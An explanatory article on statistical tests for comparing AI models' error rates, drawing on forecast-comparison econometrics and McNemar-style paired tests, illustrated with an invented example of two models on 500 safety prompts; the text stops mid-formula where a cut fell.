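# Testing whether one AI model makes fewer errors than another, and what the result says about safety

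## Errors, test questions and small differences

Developers compare AI models by giving them the same test questions and counting the errors. When a new model makes fewer errors than an older one, the gap is often only a point or two. A gap that small may be due to chance, and different questions or a second run of the same models might have reversed it. Statistical tests measure how easily chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Most of these methods are older than language models. Economists developed them to compare forecasts, and medical statisticians to compare treatments, but AI researchers have been slow to adopt them. Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, that the industry prints the best score in bold without necessarily testing whether chance could explain the lead.

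When the errors are safety failures, such as giving a stranger instructions for making a poison, a developer may also present the lower count as evidence that the new model is safer. That claim needs support from outside the test as well.

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The candidate is the new model, and the reference model is the older model or any other model it is compared with. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether an answer counts as a failure. That decision gives a loss, a number for how bad the answer is. With pass-or-fail scoring, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the average loss over the suite is the failure rate. A judge could also use a finer scale, such as grading the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 10. Miller uses scores, where higher is better, and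 a pass-or-fail loss is 1 minus the score.

### Five hundred safety prompts

In an invented example, a developer gives a reference model and a candidate model the same 500 safety prompts, all requests that a model should refuse or handle with care. The reference fails on 30 prompts (6%) and the candidate on 20 (4%). Because both models answered every prompt, the results also fit in a four-cell table.

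| | Candidate fails | Candidate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fails | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Reference passes | 8 | 462 | 470 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

The loss differential is the reference model's loss minus the candidate's on the same question, so a positive mean favours the candidate. It equals +1 on the 18 questions where only the reference fails, −1 on the 8 where only the candidate fails, and 0 on the other 474, where both models fail or both pass. The differentials sum to 10, so their mean over the 500 questions is 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

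The developer could also report that the candidate has a third fewer failures, which is equally true but sounds like a bigger improvement. The lead depends entirely on the 26 prompts out of 500 where one model fails and the other passes. The candidate does better on 18 of these and worse on the other 8, so it is not better everywhere. If five of those 18 results had been reversed, the models would be tied at 13 each.

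### From the suite to a population of questions

The totals of 30 and 20 are facts about what happened on these prompts. They become estimates when someone uses them to predict how the models will behave on other prompts, which users will certainly send. Miller makes that step precise by supposing that the questions in a suite are drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to the paper, calls this population a "question universe". Each model has some failure rate over the whole population. Nobody can observe that rate, but the model's failure rate on the suite is an estimate of it.

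The estimated failure rate depends partly on which questions are drawn. If a model's failure rate over the population is exactly 5%, a random draw of 500 questions produces 25 failures on average, but the count typically varies by about 5 in either direction. The same model could easily fail 20 questions in one draw and 30 in another. The two models in the example also had totals of 20 and 30, but they may still not be equally good, because they answered the same prompts and an unusually hard set would have raised both totals.

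The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. For a failure rate *f* on *n* independent questions, it is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*). With 500 questions, that is about 0.9 percentage points for the candidate's 4% and about 1.1 for the reference's 6%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The standard error is largest when *f* is one half, where 500 questions give 2.2 points. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that a 2-point gap in accuracy on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. That warning applies best to scores in the middle of the scale. When failure rates are a few percent, the same number of questions gives a smaller standard error in points but a larger one relative to the rate. For the candidate, 0.9 points is more than a fifth of the 4% failure rate.

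The choice of questions is one source of luck. Another is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. According to *evalci*, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) therefore distinguishes running the model again on the same questions from imagining a fresh set of questions from the same source. The error bars that its evaluation software, lm-eval, reports by default estimate how much the score would vary with fresh questions.

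Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the corresponding quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the suite, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the suite might have contained. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes the variation from which questions happened to be chosen. According to the caption of a plot of results on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond in NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

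If a customer's contract requires a pass on these exact 500 prompts, only performance on the suite matters. If the claim is about how the candidate will behave with the public, the estimand (the unknown population quantity that a measured score is used to estimate) is the average loss differential over the relevant population, and the 2-point difference is an estimate of it.

The weak point is the assumption that the 500 prompts were drawn at random, since there is no list of all possible prompts to draw them from. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) note in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, that assumptions of random sampling are often simple to write down but difficult to satisfy or verify. If a small team wrote the prompts from its own ideas about misuse, the suite can at best represent the prompts that such a team would write.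 More prompts from the same team would shrink the standard error but would not remove that limitation.

### The vocabulary of testing

A null hypothesis is the specific assumption that a test checks against the data, usually that some effect is zero. In a comparison of two models, the null hypothesis is that the average loss differential over the population is zero. Under this hypothesis, the models may still fail on different questions, as long as they fail equally often overall.

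A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation are true. Greenland and colleagues give an example of two trials that both find a difference of 3. The standard error is 2 in the first trial and 1 in the second, so the difference is 1.5 standard errors from zero in the first and 3 in the second. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, respectively. A p-value of 0.13 means that if there were no true difference and all the assumptions held, 13 in 100 such trials would find a difference of 3 or more in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

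The calculation of a p-value assumes that luck alone is at work, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true or that luck produced the result. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that such misunderstandings are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. A small p-value can also come from a broken assumption. If a developer tries several test suites and publishes only the flattering one, the published p-value means very little.

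A confidence interval gives a range of values for the estimand instead of testing a single value. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. This is roughly 2.3% to 5.7% for the candidate's failure rate and 3.9% to 8.1% for the reference's. The 95% refers to repeated use of the method. If the assumptions hold, 95 of every 100 such intervals contain the true value, though any single interval either contains it or does not.

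The models may differ significantly even though their two intervals overlap. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but the p-value for the difference is 0.03. In the 500-prompt example, separate intervals also do not account for the fact that both models were given the same prompts. An interval for the difference has to be calculated from the loss differentials.

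A test can produce two kinds of error. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means reporting a difference between two equally good models. With a cut-off of 0.05, this happens in 5% of comparisons between equal models if the other assumptions hold. A Type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which means missing a real difference. Researchers often plan for a 20% chance of a Type II error.

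Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size, so a test with 80% power has a 20% risk of missing that difference (a Type II error). Power depends on the number of questions, the size of the true difference and how much the difference between the two models' losses varies from question to question. In one of Miller's worked cases, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 969 questions. He assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, so the figure does not apply to rare pass-or-fail failures. Even with 80% power, Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two teams independently test for the same real difference, there is a 32% chance that one finds it significant and the other does not.

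Under these conventions, the accepted chance of missing a real difference is four times the accepted chance of a false alarm. That may suit a scientist who does not want to announce a discovery too soon, but it suits a safety team less well when the team might miss that a candidate model has become worse.

### What two points leave open

A difference of two percentage points raises three separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The most basic is whether the difference is luck. The size of the gap is a poor guide to this, as an invented example from Miller shows. His model "Dreadnought" beats his model "Galleon" by 3.1 points on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual one, while Galleon wins by 2.5 points in mathematics. Only the mathematics gap is statistically significant, although it is the smallest, because the mathematics test has 5,000 questions. The coding test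 has 164, and the multilingual test's 2,500 questions are translations of only 250 problems. For the 500 safety prompts, the natural evidence is the split of 18 against 8, which a paired test uses directly.

A real difference may be too small to matter, or it may be important even though the test was too weak to confirm it. The American Statistical Association's position, set out by Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, is that a p-value measures neither the size of an effect nor its importance. With enough questions, any difference becomes statistically significant. On a suite of 500,000 prompts, even a gap of 0.2 percentage points between failure rates of around 5% would be clearly significant. Whether a gap of 2 points, such as 6% against 4%, matters depends on how often people send such prompts and on what a failure does. Over a million requests that resemble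 the suite, 2 points come to 20,000 failures. If each failure is a tactless remark, a developer might reasonably give more weight to cost or speed. If each is usable help with an attack, 20,000 fewer is a great deal, and the 40,000 that remain at a 4% failure rate are even more pressing. Somebody has to decide how large a difference matters, preferably before seeing the results, because statistics cannot supply that threshold.

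Even a real and sizeable reduction in failures doesn't establish that the candidate is safer. That depends on what "safer" covers and how well the prompts represent actual use. A pass-or-fail loss counts every failure as 1, however harmful it is. Suppose the 18 prompts that only the reference fails are requests for insults, and the 8 that only the candidate fails are requests for help making a pathogen more dangerous. The candidate would still have the lower failure rate, by the same 2 points, but few people would want to release it for that reason.

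## The hypothesis of equal predictive accuracy

Economists had to separate skill from luck long before anyone compared language models, because several forecasters often predict the same figure. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) compares two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists, and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Diebold supposes that the average loss, measured as squared forecast error, is 1.80 for the survey and 1.92 for the bonds. The survey's loss is lower, but one of the two would have a lower loss in almost any sample, even if both were equally accurate in the long run.

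Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano developed a test for this situation in the summer of 1991, when Diebold was visiting the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *Econometrica* rejected their paper with a quarter-page report whose writer was bewildered that anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* published it in 1995, and by August 2012 it had more than 3,000 citations. The test was appealing because it works under general conditions. According to the abstract of *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (Diebold and Mariano, 1991), the loss need not be squared error or even symmetric, and the forecast errors may be non-normal and correlated, both over time and between the two forecasters.

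### How the test works

The Diebold–Mariano test works on loss differentials, one for each period instead of one for each question. Its null hypothesis, called equal predictive accuracy, is that their expected value is zero. The test statistic is the average of the observed differentials divided by the standard error of that average:

DM = *d̄* / SE(*d̄*).

If the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, this ratio approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A value above 1.96 or below -1.96 then occurs about 5% of the time, so it counts as significant at the usual level. In Diebold's example, with the bonds as the reference and the survey as the candidate, the average differential is 0.12. He gives no standard error. A standard error of 0.05 would make the statistic 2.4, and the survey's lead would be hard to attribute to chance, while a standard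 error of 0.10 would make it 1.2, which chance could easily produce.

The test assumes only that the loss differential is covariance stationary. Its expected value must be the same in every period, its variance must be finite and above zero, and the covariance between two differentials may depend only on how far apart they are in time. Diebold concedes that no economic series meets this condition exactly but considers it a useful approximation in many cases. One reason is that the two forecasters share much of their information, so the effect of a turbulent decade that raises both losses can cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other. He also recommends checking the assumption, for example by plotting the differentials and looking for trends or breaks. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that when the expected differential changes over time, the estimate of its variance grows without limit.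 In very large samples the standard test then almost never rejects a true null hypothesis of equal average accuracy, and it can also miss real differences.

### Errors that come in runs

The standard error is the difficult part of the formula. Suppose economists forecast inflation four quarters ahead, and the oil price then jumps unexpectedly. The jump spoils four forecasts in a row, because the economists made all four before it happened. The loss differentials in neighbouring quarters may therefore be similar, and forty of them carry less information than forty independent observations would.

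The long-run variance allows for this. It is the ordinary variance of the differentials, γ₀, plus twice the sum of their covariances at one period apart, two periods apart and so on:

σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …).

The standard error of the average over *n* periods is then √(σ²/*n*). If the correlation between differentials is 0.5 one period apart and halves with each additional period, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance. Forty quarters then give an average about as precise as 13 independent ones would, and a researcher who ignored the dependence would report a standard error too small by a factor of 1.7.

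These covariances have to be estimated from the same short series. Diebold and Mariano reasoned that the errors of an optimal forecast made *h* periods ahead are correlated only up to *h* − 1 periods apart, so they cut the sum off there. In small samples the resulting variance estimate can be badly wrong or even negative, which makes the statistic impossible to compute. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts made six periods ahead and got a negative estimate about 20% of the time with 16 observations and more than 40% of the time with 8.

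Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, had already proposed a correction for small samples, which is now in routine use. It multiplies the statistic by

√[(*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*) / *n*]

and takes the cut-off from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. For 75 forecasts made 12 periods ahead, the multiplier is 0.85, so a statistic of 2.2 falls to about 1.9 and is no longer significant. For forecasts made one period ahead the multiplier is √((*n* − 1)/*n*), which hardly matters unless the sample is tiny.

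The normal distribution gives the right cut-off only if the long-run variance is known almost exactly, but an estimate from a short series is noisy. Newer "fixed-smoothing" methods include covariances over a longer stretch of time and take their cut-offs from a theory that allows for this noise, which makes the cut-offs wider. In *ForeComp*, a paper on a software package for these tests, Shin and Schor (2026) compared the options on simulated data. The two forecasts were equally accurate, so every rejection was a false alarm and the rate should have been about 5%. With 75 observations, the rejection rates were as follows.

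| Method | 1 period ahead | 3 periods ahead | 12 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| With the 1997 correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| More covariances, normal cut-off | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| More covariances, fixed-smoothing cut-off | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

At the longest horizon, the original test raises three times as many false alarms as it should. Adding covariances without widening the cut-off does not fix this, and it makes the problem worse at shorter horizons. With 1,000 observations, the original test's false-alarm rate at 12 periods ahead falls to 4.0%, so the problem mostly affects short series.

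On real data, the choice of test can determine whether a difference is significant. Shin and Schor compared the survey's forecasts of current-quarter US output growth with a simple no-change rule over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic was 2.79, well above its cut-off of 1.96, so the difference was significant. A fixed-smoothing version gave 2.26, but its cut-off at that sample size is about 2.64, so the difference was not significant. They advise trusting the fixed-smoothing result when the two disagree. Their simulations support that advice more strongly for long horizons than for a case like this one, because the original test performed well in the simulations at one period ahead.

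When the dependence is strong, even these methods can miss a real difference in accuracy or find a false one. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated 50 periods in which one forecast was truly better, and varied the persistence of the variable behind the forecasts from 0 (no memory) towards 1 (very long memory). A fixed-smoothing test detected the difference 87% of the time with no persistence, but only 16% of the time with a persistence of 0.8. They also simulated equally accurate forecasts, and the same test wrongly found a difference in half of all samples once persistence reached 0.95.

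Coroneo and Iacone illustrate the loss of power with euro-area inflation from 2010 to 2020. A simple statistical model predicted inflation one quarter ahead with a mean squared error of 0.135, while a constant forecast of 2% had a mean squared error of 1.418. They report that the constant forecast was less accurate at short horizons, but its errors were so persistent that the test failed to reject equal accuracy. They point out that a good forecast may be harder to distinguish from a bad one than from one that is nearly as good.

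### Independent questions and the paired z-test

Unlike quarterly forecasts, the questions in an ordinary evaluation suite come in an arbitrary order. If they are independent draws, their loss differentials are also independent, so all the covariances in the long-run variance are zero and only the ordinary variance is left. The Diebold–Mariano statistic then becomes the average differential divided by √(variance/*n*), which is the statistic for a paired z-test.

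For the 500 safety prompts, the average differential is 0.02. The squared differential is 1 on the 26 prompts where the models disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 26/500 = 0.052, and subtracting 0.02² gives a variance of 0.0516. The standard error is √(0.0516/500), or 1.02 percentage points. The statistic is 0.02/0.0102 = 1.97, with a p-value of 0.049, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 3.99 points. The candidate's lead is barely significant at the 5% level, and a slightly different approximation could easily make it nonsignificant.

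Because the test accepts almost any loss, a developer can also give some failures more weight than others. In the earlier variant, the reference's 18 separate failures are insults and the candidate's 8 are help with a pathogen. If a pathogen failure counts as 10 and an insult as 1, the differentials sum to 18 − 80 = −62. The average is −0.124, its standard error is 0.057, and the statistic is −2.18. The difference is again significant, but it now favours the reference. This result depends on the weight of 10, which is a judgement about harm.

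Much of the econometricians' work on serial dependence is therefore unnecessary for a suite of separate questions, but it is relevant when the data have an order in time. For example, if a company compares two deployed systems by their daily failure rates, a new jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals) will spread over several days and affect neighbouring observations. Related questions, such as paraphrases of one scenario, also break the independence assumption, but they require a clustered standard error, which does not depend on order. The normal approximation is poor when failures are very rare, even if the questions are independent.

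### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Two decades later, Diebold's main complaint was that economists were using the test for a purpose it was not meant for. The test takes forecast errors as given, so the analyst need not know whether the forecasts came from an equation, a poll, a market or an expert's hunch. In most of the later literature, researchers used it to compare economic models instead. They would take a historical series, fit two models to the first part, use them to "forecast" the rest, and treat the more accurate model as the better description of the economy. Diebold admits that he and Mariano had encouraged this with some brief speculation in their concluding remarks.

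Diebold objects that this procedure wastes data. To find out which model is closer to the truth, he argues, the researcher should fit both to the entire series and penalise the more complicated one. The Schwarz criterion, for instance, is *k* ln *T* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of fitted parameters, *T* the number of observations and *L* the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data. The researcher chooses the model with the lower value. Diebold thinks that holding back part of the data gives little of the protection many researchers expect against models that fit the past too closely, since a researcher can also try several places to split the series and report the most flattering one. He still finds held-back data useful for studying when one model predicted better than another, for example in recessions.

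Kenneth West, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken developed the theory for comparing models in this way. West's 1996 paper accounts for the models' parameters being estimates. His null hypothesis is that the two models would be equally accurate if each used its population parameter values, which its estimates would approach with unlimited data. West's method does not work when one model is nested in the other, meaning that the smaller model is the larger one with some parameters set to zero. If the extra parameters are useless, the two models make identical forecasts at their population values, so the difference between their losses has no variance. Clark and McCracken showed in 2001 that the test statistic does not follow a normal distribution in this case.

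Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, explain that when the extra parameters are useless, the larger model should be expected to do worse in the sample, because estimating them adds noise to its forecasts. For example, if a series is pure noise around zero, predicting the average of the last 10 values gives a squared error about 10% larger than predicting zero every time. In one set of their simulations, with 144 forecasts, the larger model had the higher error 90% of the time even though the two models were equal in West's sense. A test that ignores this shift finds in favour of the larger model far too rarely, and nominal 10% tests rejected less than 2% of the time. Clark and West estimate the added noise from the average squared difference between the two forecasts and subtract it from the larger model's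 error, which raises the rejection rate to between 7% and 9%.

Their application to exchange rates shows that the two kinds of comparison can lead to different conclusions. They compared a model based on interest rates with a forecast that the exchange rate would not change. For the Swiss franc, the no-change forecast had the smaller error, but the adjusted test rejected the hypothesis that changes in the exchange rate are unpredictable. Both results can be true because interest rates may carry some information about the franc even if the estimated model's forecasts have larger errors.

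*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) evaluates the "forecasting method", which includes the model, the procedure for estimating it and the stretch of past data used. A large, correct model can forecast worse than a small, wrong one if there is too little data to estimate its parameters precisely. In that case, West's test tends to choose the large model, while Giacomini and White's may choose the small one. They re-estimate both models on a moving window of fixed length, so estimation noise remains however long the evaluation lasts. This also lets them compare nested models with ordinary cut-offs.

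Their null hypothesis is also stricter, because it requires that nothing known in advance can predict which method will do better next time. To test it, they check whether the loss differential is related to variables such as the state of the business cycle. Similarly, a candidate language model might fail 2 percentage points less often than the reference on English prompts and 2 points more often on prompts in other languages. If the suite contains equal numbers of each, the average differential is zero and the ordinary null hypothesis is true, but the prompt's language still predicts which model is safer to use.

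*Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) cites a proof by Zhu and Timmermann that Giacomini and White's null hypothesis cannot hold under a moving window unless the data meet a restrictive condition on how long past values affect later ones.

### When the two models are nearly identical

Corradi and colleagues study a wider class of difficult cases, which they call overlapping models. These models use different sets of predictors, but only the predictors they share, or none at all, help with forecasting. Once the parameter estimates converge, both models make practically the same forecasts. The average loss differential and its standard error both shrink towards zero, so the test statistic, which is their ratio, depends on which shrinks faster. With the usual estimate of the long-run variance, the average shrinks faster, so the statistic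 tends to zero and the test almost never rejects equal accuracy.

Corradi and colleagues add a small amount of random noise to the differentials and include it in the standard error. When the models really differ, the noise is too small to matter. When they are almost the same, the noise dominates and restores the normal distribution, but the result can then depend on the random draw. If many researchers tested the same data from two overlapping and equally accurate models, each with fresh noise, 5% of them would report a difference. Corradi and colleagues suggest that researchers who object to this can repeat the draw and reject equal accuracy only if every repetition is significant. With three draws, the chance of a false alarm in such a case falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the test also becomes worse at detecting small differences.

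AI developers often compare a model with a light fine-tune of itself, which has had a little extra training to change one habit. Nobody re-estimates anything during this test, but the variance can still collapse in much the same way. Suppose that the reference and the fine-tuned candidate get the same grade on 496 of the 500 prompts, and that the candidate does better on the other four. The average differential is 0.8 points, its standard error is 0.4 points, and the statistic is 2.01. The improvement is therefore statistically significant, but it is based on only four prompts. If the models were equally good and each were as likely as the other to do better on each of these prompts, the same model would do better on all four one time in eight.

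The large number of prompts is falsely reassuring here. When all the discordant pairs favour one model, the statistic is roughly the square root of their number, so four of them produce a value of about 2 whether the suite has 500 prompts or 50,000. If there are no discordant pairs, the statistic is zero divided by zero and the test has no result. Adding artificial noise would not be a safe fix, because Corradi and colleagues prove their main results for smooth loss functions, and a pass-or-fail loss jumps from 0 to 1. Collecting more prompts of the kind that the fine-tuning was meant to affect would be more useful, although the estimand would then be the difference on those prompts rather than over general use.

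### Two systems or two training methods

Comparing two released AI systems fits Diebold and Mariano's original purpose well. The systems' training is over, and the evaluator sees only their answers, much as an economist sees only the numbers that a survey or a bond market produces. Diebold counts comparing proprietary models supplied by a third party among the test's proper uses. Chance enters only through the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers, so it doesn't matter that a language model has billions of estimated parameters or that the candidate may be a modified copy of the reference.

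Clark and West's adjustment would be a mistake in such a comparison. It removes the part of the larger model's error that comes from noisy estimation, and so tests whether the additions to the model have some value in principle. But users of a deployed system are affected by that noise too, so a candidate that fails more often than the reference is the worse choice on this suite, even if its training included a good idea.

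The systems have to stay fixed. A company may change a model or its safety filters without changing the model's name, so a result from March is weak evidence about the version on sale in June. The evaluation also has to resemble a real forecast, made before the answer was known. Diebold warns that economists who test forecasting methods on historical data often use revised figures that nobody had at the time. If a candidate's training data included the questions in the suite, its low loss is unreliable for a similar reason.

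Claims about training methods are harder to support. A developer who says that a new safety-training recipe reduces failures is making a claim about the models the recipe tends to produce, and the candidate is only one of them. Training involves chance, so a second run of the same recipe would produce a somewhat different model. Suppose that failure rates vary between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference between two models from equally good recipes would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Combining this with the 1.02 points that come from the choice of prompts raises the standard error to about 1.7 points. The candidate's lead of 2 points is then only 1.15 standard errors from zero, and adding more prompts could not bring the standard error below 1.4 points.

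Giacomini and White's econometric approach comes closest to this kind of claim, because it is used to evaluate the procedure along with the model. But their evidence comes from re-estimating each model for every forecast, hundreds of times in a typical study, while a developer with one candidate and one reference has a single training run of each. Diebold recommends comparing models by fitting them to all the data and penalising complexity, but outsiders rarely have the training data or the likelihoods, and how well a model fits internet text doesn't measure how often it gives dangerous help.

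The direct solution is to repeat the training and treat each run as an observation. Training a frontier model from scratch is too expensive to repeat, but a light fine-tune can often be repeated with different random seeds. In the example above, averaging ten runs of each recipe would reduce the variation due to training from 1.4 points to about 0.45.

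## Paired tests for answers scored pass or fail

The candidate failed 10 fewer of the 500 safety prompts, a difference that is just significant by the paired z-test, with a p-value of 0.049. Other standard tests of the same results give p-values as high as 0.15.

| Test | Data used | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired z-test | totals of 30 and 20 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Paired z-test | 500 loss differentials | 1.97 | 0.049 |
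| McNemar, chi-squared | split of 18 to 8 | 3.85 | 0.0499 |
| McNemar, continuity-corrected | split of 18 to 8 | 3.12 | 0.078 |
| McNemar, exact binomial | split of 18 to 8 | none | 0.076 |
| McNemar, mid-p | split of 18 to 8 | none | 0.052 |

The unpaired test gives a much larger p-value because it ignores which prompts each model failed. The other five tests differ only in how they calculate the effect of chance. A developer who chose the test after seeing the results could therefore decide whether to announce an improvement.

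### What pairing gains

The unpaired z-test treats the two totals as if the models had answered separate sets of prompts. For a single prompt, the variance of the loss is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564 for the reference and 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 for the candidate. The standard error of the difference between the failure rates is then

√((0.0564 + 0.0384)/500) = 1.38 percentage points,

which puts the 2-point lead only 1.45 standard errors from zero. Miller notes that an analyst can still use this method when two companies publish only their scores and standard errors, even if their models answered different questions.

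When both models answer the same prompts, the variance of the difference has another term. If *R* is the reference's loss and *C* is the candidate's,

Var(*R* − *C*) = Var(*R*) + Var(*C*) − 2 Cov(*R*, *C*).

The covariance measures how much the two losses vary together. For pass-or-fail losses, it is the share of prompts on which both models fail, minus the product of their failure rates. If the failures were unrelated, both models would fail on about 6% × 4% = 0.24% of prompts, or roughly one prompt in this suite. Both fail on 12 prompts (2.4%), so the covariance is 0.024 − 0.0024 = 0.0216. Subtracting twice the covariance lowers the variance from 0.0948 to 0.0516, and the standard error falls from 1.38 points to 1.02. An unpaired test would need about 920 prompts per model to be as precise.

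Pairing helps because a difficult prompt tends to raise both models' losses, and subtracting one loss from the other removes the part they share. If the models tend to fail on different prompts, the covariance is negative and pairing increases the variance. The increase is small when failure rates are this low. It would have been only 5% here even if the two models had never failed on the same prompt.

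When the two losses have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance by a proportion equal to their correlation. Miller's worked example uses a correlation of 0.5. He reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12, a reduction of half. His figure of 969 questions should therefore be about 727.

The gain can be larger on real benchmarks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared every pair of five open-weight models on four public tests, for a total of 40 comparisons. To reach the same power, an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. This ratio ranged from 1.3 to 5.4 and was largest where the two models' results were most strongly correlated.

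### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, which here are the 26 prompts that exactly one model fails. If the models have equal failure rates over the population, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The usual version of the test compares

(18 − 8)² / (18 + 8) = 3.85

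with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 5% cut-off is 3.84. This is almost the square of the paired z-statistic. The small discrepancy arises because the paired z-test subtracts the squared average differential when it estimates the variance, while McNemar's test takes the average to be zero, as the null hypothesis states.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) justifies the test by saying that pairs on which two measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them. These pairs do not help show which model is better, but they are needed to calculate the size of the difference. A split of 18 to 8 has the same p-value in a suite of 500 prompts as in one of 50,000, but the difference in failure rates is 2 percentage points in the smaller suite and 0.02 in the larger one.

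The chi-squared distribution only approximates the probabilities of coin tossing. The exact version of McNemar's test, also known as a sign test, uses the binomial distribution directly. The chance of 8 or fewer heads in 26 tosses is 3.8%, and doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives a p-value of 0.076. For a small test, you can do the calculation by hand. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes 8 of the old method's errors and breaks one correct answer. Of the 512 possible outcomes of nine tosses, 20 are at least that uneven, so the p-value is 0.039. *PriorProof* (2026), a paper on measuring the novelty of mathematical proofs, reports a split of 15 to 8 between a language model and its own method, with an exact p-value of 0.21. The safety example's split of 18 to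 8 has only three more pairs on the winning side, so a few pairs can change the p-value a lot.

The exact and chi-squared versions can give different results because the number of heads is always a whole number, so no cut-off gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. With 26 fair tosses, a split of 18 to 8 or more uneven occurs 7.6% of the time, and a split of 19 to 7 or more uneven occurs 2.9% of the time. The chi-squared version rejects at 18 to 8, so it gives more false alarms than the 5% allowed. The exact version requires 19 to 7, so it gives fewer but misses more real differences.

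Two other versions of the test adjust for this. The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring, which gives (10 − 1)²/26 = 3.12 and a p-value close to the exact one. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the exact p-value from 0.076 to 0.052. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe mid-p tests as a balance between exact methods, which are too conservative, and approximate methods, which often exceed their stated false-alarm rate.

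Researchers disagree about when the chi-squared approximation is good enough. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), a paper on evaluation software, switches to the exact test below 10 discordant pairs. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the mid-p version below 20. Under either rule, a developer with 26 discordant pairs would use the approximation and report a significant result.

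In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, every version had a false-alarm rate within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. The exact and continuity-corrected versions detected real differences about 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the chi-squared and mid-p versions. Those simulations used failure rates from 10% to 50%, which usually produce more discordant pairs than there are in the safety example.

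A developer claiming an improvement has good reason to use the exact test, because its false-alarm rate cannot exceed 5% if the prompts are independent. But the test is conservative, which makes it easier to miss a deterioration, so a safety team checking whether a candidate has become worse has less reason to use it. All versions of McNemar's test need adjusting if the prompts come in related groups or if each model answers every prompt several times.

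### Permutation and bootstrap tests

A permutation test gives the exact result without the binomial formula and also works for other kinds of score. If the two models are interchangeable, swapping their names on any prompt produces an equally likely set of results. The analyst tosses a coin for each prompt, swaps the names if it lands heads, and recalculates the difference between the models. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the observed one. In the example, swapping changes nothing on the 474 prompts where the models agree and reverses the sign of the difference on the other 26. Those 26 signs have about 67 million combinations, and 7.6% of them give a gap of 10 or more, which matches the p-value from the exact McNemar test.

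The method is most useful when the score is not an average over questions. Suppose that the developer adds harmless prompts to the suite to detect models that refuse too much. One possible score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

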